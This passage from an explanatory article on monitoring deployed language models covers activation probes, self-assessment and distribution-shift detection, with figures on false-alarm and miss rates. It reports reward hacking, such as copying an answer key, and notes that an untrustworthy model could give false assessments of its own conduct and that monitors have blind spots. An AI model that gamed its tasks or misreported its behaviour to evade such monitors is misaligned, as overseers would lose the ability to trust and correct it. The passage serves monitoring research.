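This is encouraging evidence that a probe can work beyond its training data, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 can still make many errors at a strict threshold. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, it would catch only about a third of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 60% at 5%, a more realistic rate for a first filter.

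In the control setting, the harm may come from the model instead of the user. A common example is reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on which of three open models was tested on which of three benchmarks.

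Researchers built probes for reward hacking from simple, synthetic examples of code by taking the difference between a model's average activations with and without reward hacking. To check what the resulting direction represents, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests but not in normal use. The probes detected reward hacking that a language model missed when it read the written reasoning, and they worked on data unlike their training examples. A company could use them to decide when to pause a training run or to find tasks that can't be completed honestly.

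Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The measured rates also depend on a broad definition that includes reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a remembered solution. False alarms are a bigger concern for a monitor in deployment. A direction that responds to passages about cheating might also respond when a customer reports a scam, even if the assistant handles the report honestly. When more than half of all attempts are positive, most flags will be correct even at a false-alarm rate that would be unmanageable on the bank's traffic.

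### Reading activations or asking the model

An operator could ask a language model whether a conversation is harmful instead of using a probe. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared the two approaches on a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. They tested how well each approach detected violence and harassment in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, identified wrong answers to factual questions, and classified the sentiment of film reviews.

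The researchers found that asking the model about a passage, such as whether it contains violence, is a reasonable choice when computation isn't limited, and it needs no labelled examples. Probes did substantially better with enough training data. The researchers prefer prompted probing, which combines the two methods. They give the model the passage and the question, but apply a probe to the activations instead of using the model's answer. This needed fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe and generalised well, for example between English and other languages.

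The drawback is that the model has to process the conversation again. It must do this once for each category of harm if the question comes before the conversation, but just once for all categories if the question comes only at the end. For a 2,000-token conversation, ten categories and 30-token questions, putting the questions at the end reduces the extra processing from about 20,300 tokens to 2,300.

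Tillman and Mossing recommend probes on SAE features when there is no computation to spare for a second reading, because these did better than probes on raw activations. They took each feature's maximum activation across the passage, then trained the probe on the most informative features. Earlier comparisons that they cite found little or no benefit from SAEs unless researchers took the maximum, so this step may matter as much as the features. The choice between an average and a maximum also decided whether the probe worked on long prompts.

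Anthropic has since deployed a version of asking the model, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). A short instruction appended after each of Claude's responses prompts it to briefly assess whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. Claude doesn't have to read the conversation again because the intermediate results from processing it are still in memory.

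On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so misuse that both miss doesn't count as an error. However, Zhang and colleagues report that, since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified.

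A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), gives further details of Anthropic's results. Self-assessment added less than 2% to the computation on live traffic. In a test of four model sizes, the share of violations detected rose from about 16% with the smallest model to 96% with the largest. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud or cyberattacks from the training data, detection of those harms hardly fell. This is an advantage over a probe with a fixed set of labels, since new kinds of misuse will appear after training.

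According to 凤凰网, self-assessment was much less effective at blocking attacks as they happened, lowering their success rate only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background and groups the flags by organisation every night. Grouping works like a stream alarm for each customer and makes a 1% false-alarm rate much easier to manage. A customer with 200 harmless conversations a day would get about two false flags, so 30 flags would stand out even if no single one were convincing.

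Self-assessment suits cases in which the user is the adversary and the operator can trust the model. It suits AI control less well, because an untrustworthy model could give a false assessment of its own conduct. A probe doesn't rely on the model to report honestly, but it works only if the activations in deployment still carry the signal that its builders found in their examples.

### Named harms and unexpected shifts

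All of these monitors detect something a person has already defined: a weapons request, a high-stakes conversation or reward hacking. They are trained on labelled examples or prompted with a written description. A shift monitor should instead react to any departure from the reference data.

Misuse detection and shift monitoring can easily disagree. When customers ask the bank's assistant about a card it has no instructions for, their questions are harmless, so a probe for cyberattacks should give them a low score and self-assessment should find no misuse. Yet the assistant may answer every question wrongly. Conversely, a request for malware should raise an alarm even if the service has received similar requests since launch. Mechanistic anomaly detection is closer to shift monitoring because it starts from trusted cases instead of a list of harms, but neither the Anthropic nor the Google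 DeepMind cascade includes it.

A harm probe can still reveal distribution shift, but only shift that affects the harm it monitors. If the bank's flag rate for fraud doubled in a week, its users' behaviour would probably have changed, and a sequential test on the flags could detect this.

An ID-only score could fill part of the gap. Besides catching unsupported requests, it could indicate when a harm probe is operating in conditions where no one has tested it. The cascade would escalate a conversation if either the probe's score or the novelty score was high. In a system like Anthropic's, a novelty threshold that flagged 1% of normal traffic would raise escalations from 5.5% to at most 6.5%, increasing the reviewer's workload by less than a fifth.

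That estimate holds only while traffic stays normal. Mahalanobis distance flagged essentially all of the harmless paraphrases in SCOPE's bank test, so if a tenth of the traffic changed style in that way, escalations would rise to about 15% and the reviewer's workload would nearly triple. For novel inputs, the reviewer should check whether the assistant has instructions that cover the request and whether its answer follows them. A reviewer that checks only for weapons or cyberattacks would correctly clear a query about the new card, and the bank would learn nothing from the escalation.

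Detecting distribution shift doesn't always require activations. Counting tokens would have been enough to show that prompts of 900,000 tokens were unlike the short ones used to train Google DeepMind's probes.

It is unclear whether any company monitors live traffic with an ID-only score, meaning one fitted on normal traffic alone. Cunningham and colleagues describe a production system that uses a trained probe and a trained classifier. Kramár and colleagues compare trained probes with prompted language models, and their main comparison doesn't include an ID-only score. Companies might still monitor for drift without publishing the details. But the strongest public evidence from deployment is about probes trained with labels, and it can't be applied to ID-only scores.

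AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to the primer, many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers poorly understand how well they work and where they fail. It also warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops.

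The miss rate on live traffic is especially hard to measure. In the bank's cascade, the probe passes about 950,000 queries a day, including five anomalies that it misses. If staff checked a random 10,000 of the passed queries every day, they would find a missed anomaly about once every 19 days. Developers therefore use simulated attacks to estimate misses, although the evaluation probes in an earlier section suggest that test prompts can differ from real ones in ways that are detectable in a model's activations.

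Random checks work much better for common problems than for rare ones. If a tenth of the bank's queries concerned the new card, a random sample of 200 would contain about 20 of them, and staff would notice the change without reading any activations. To justify its upkeep, an internal shift monitor has to detect changes sooner than random sampling would, or detect smaller changes.
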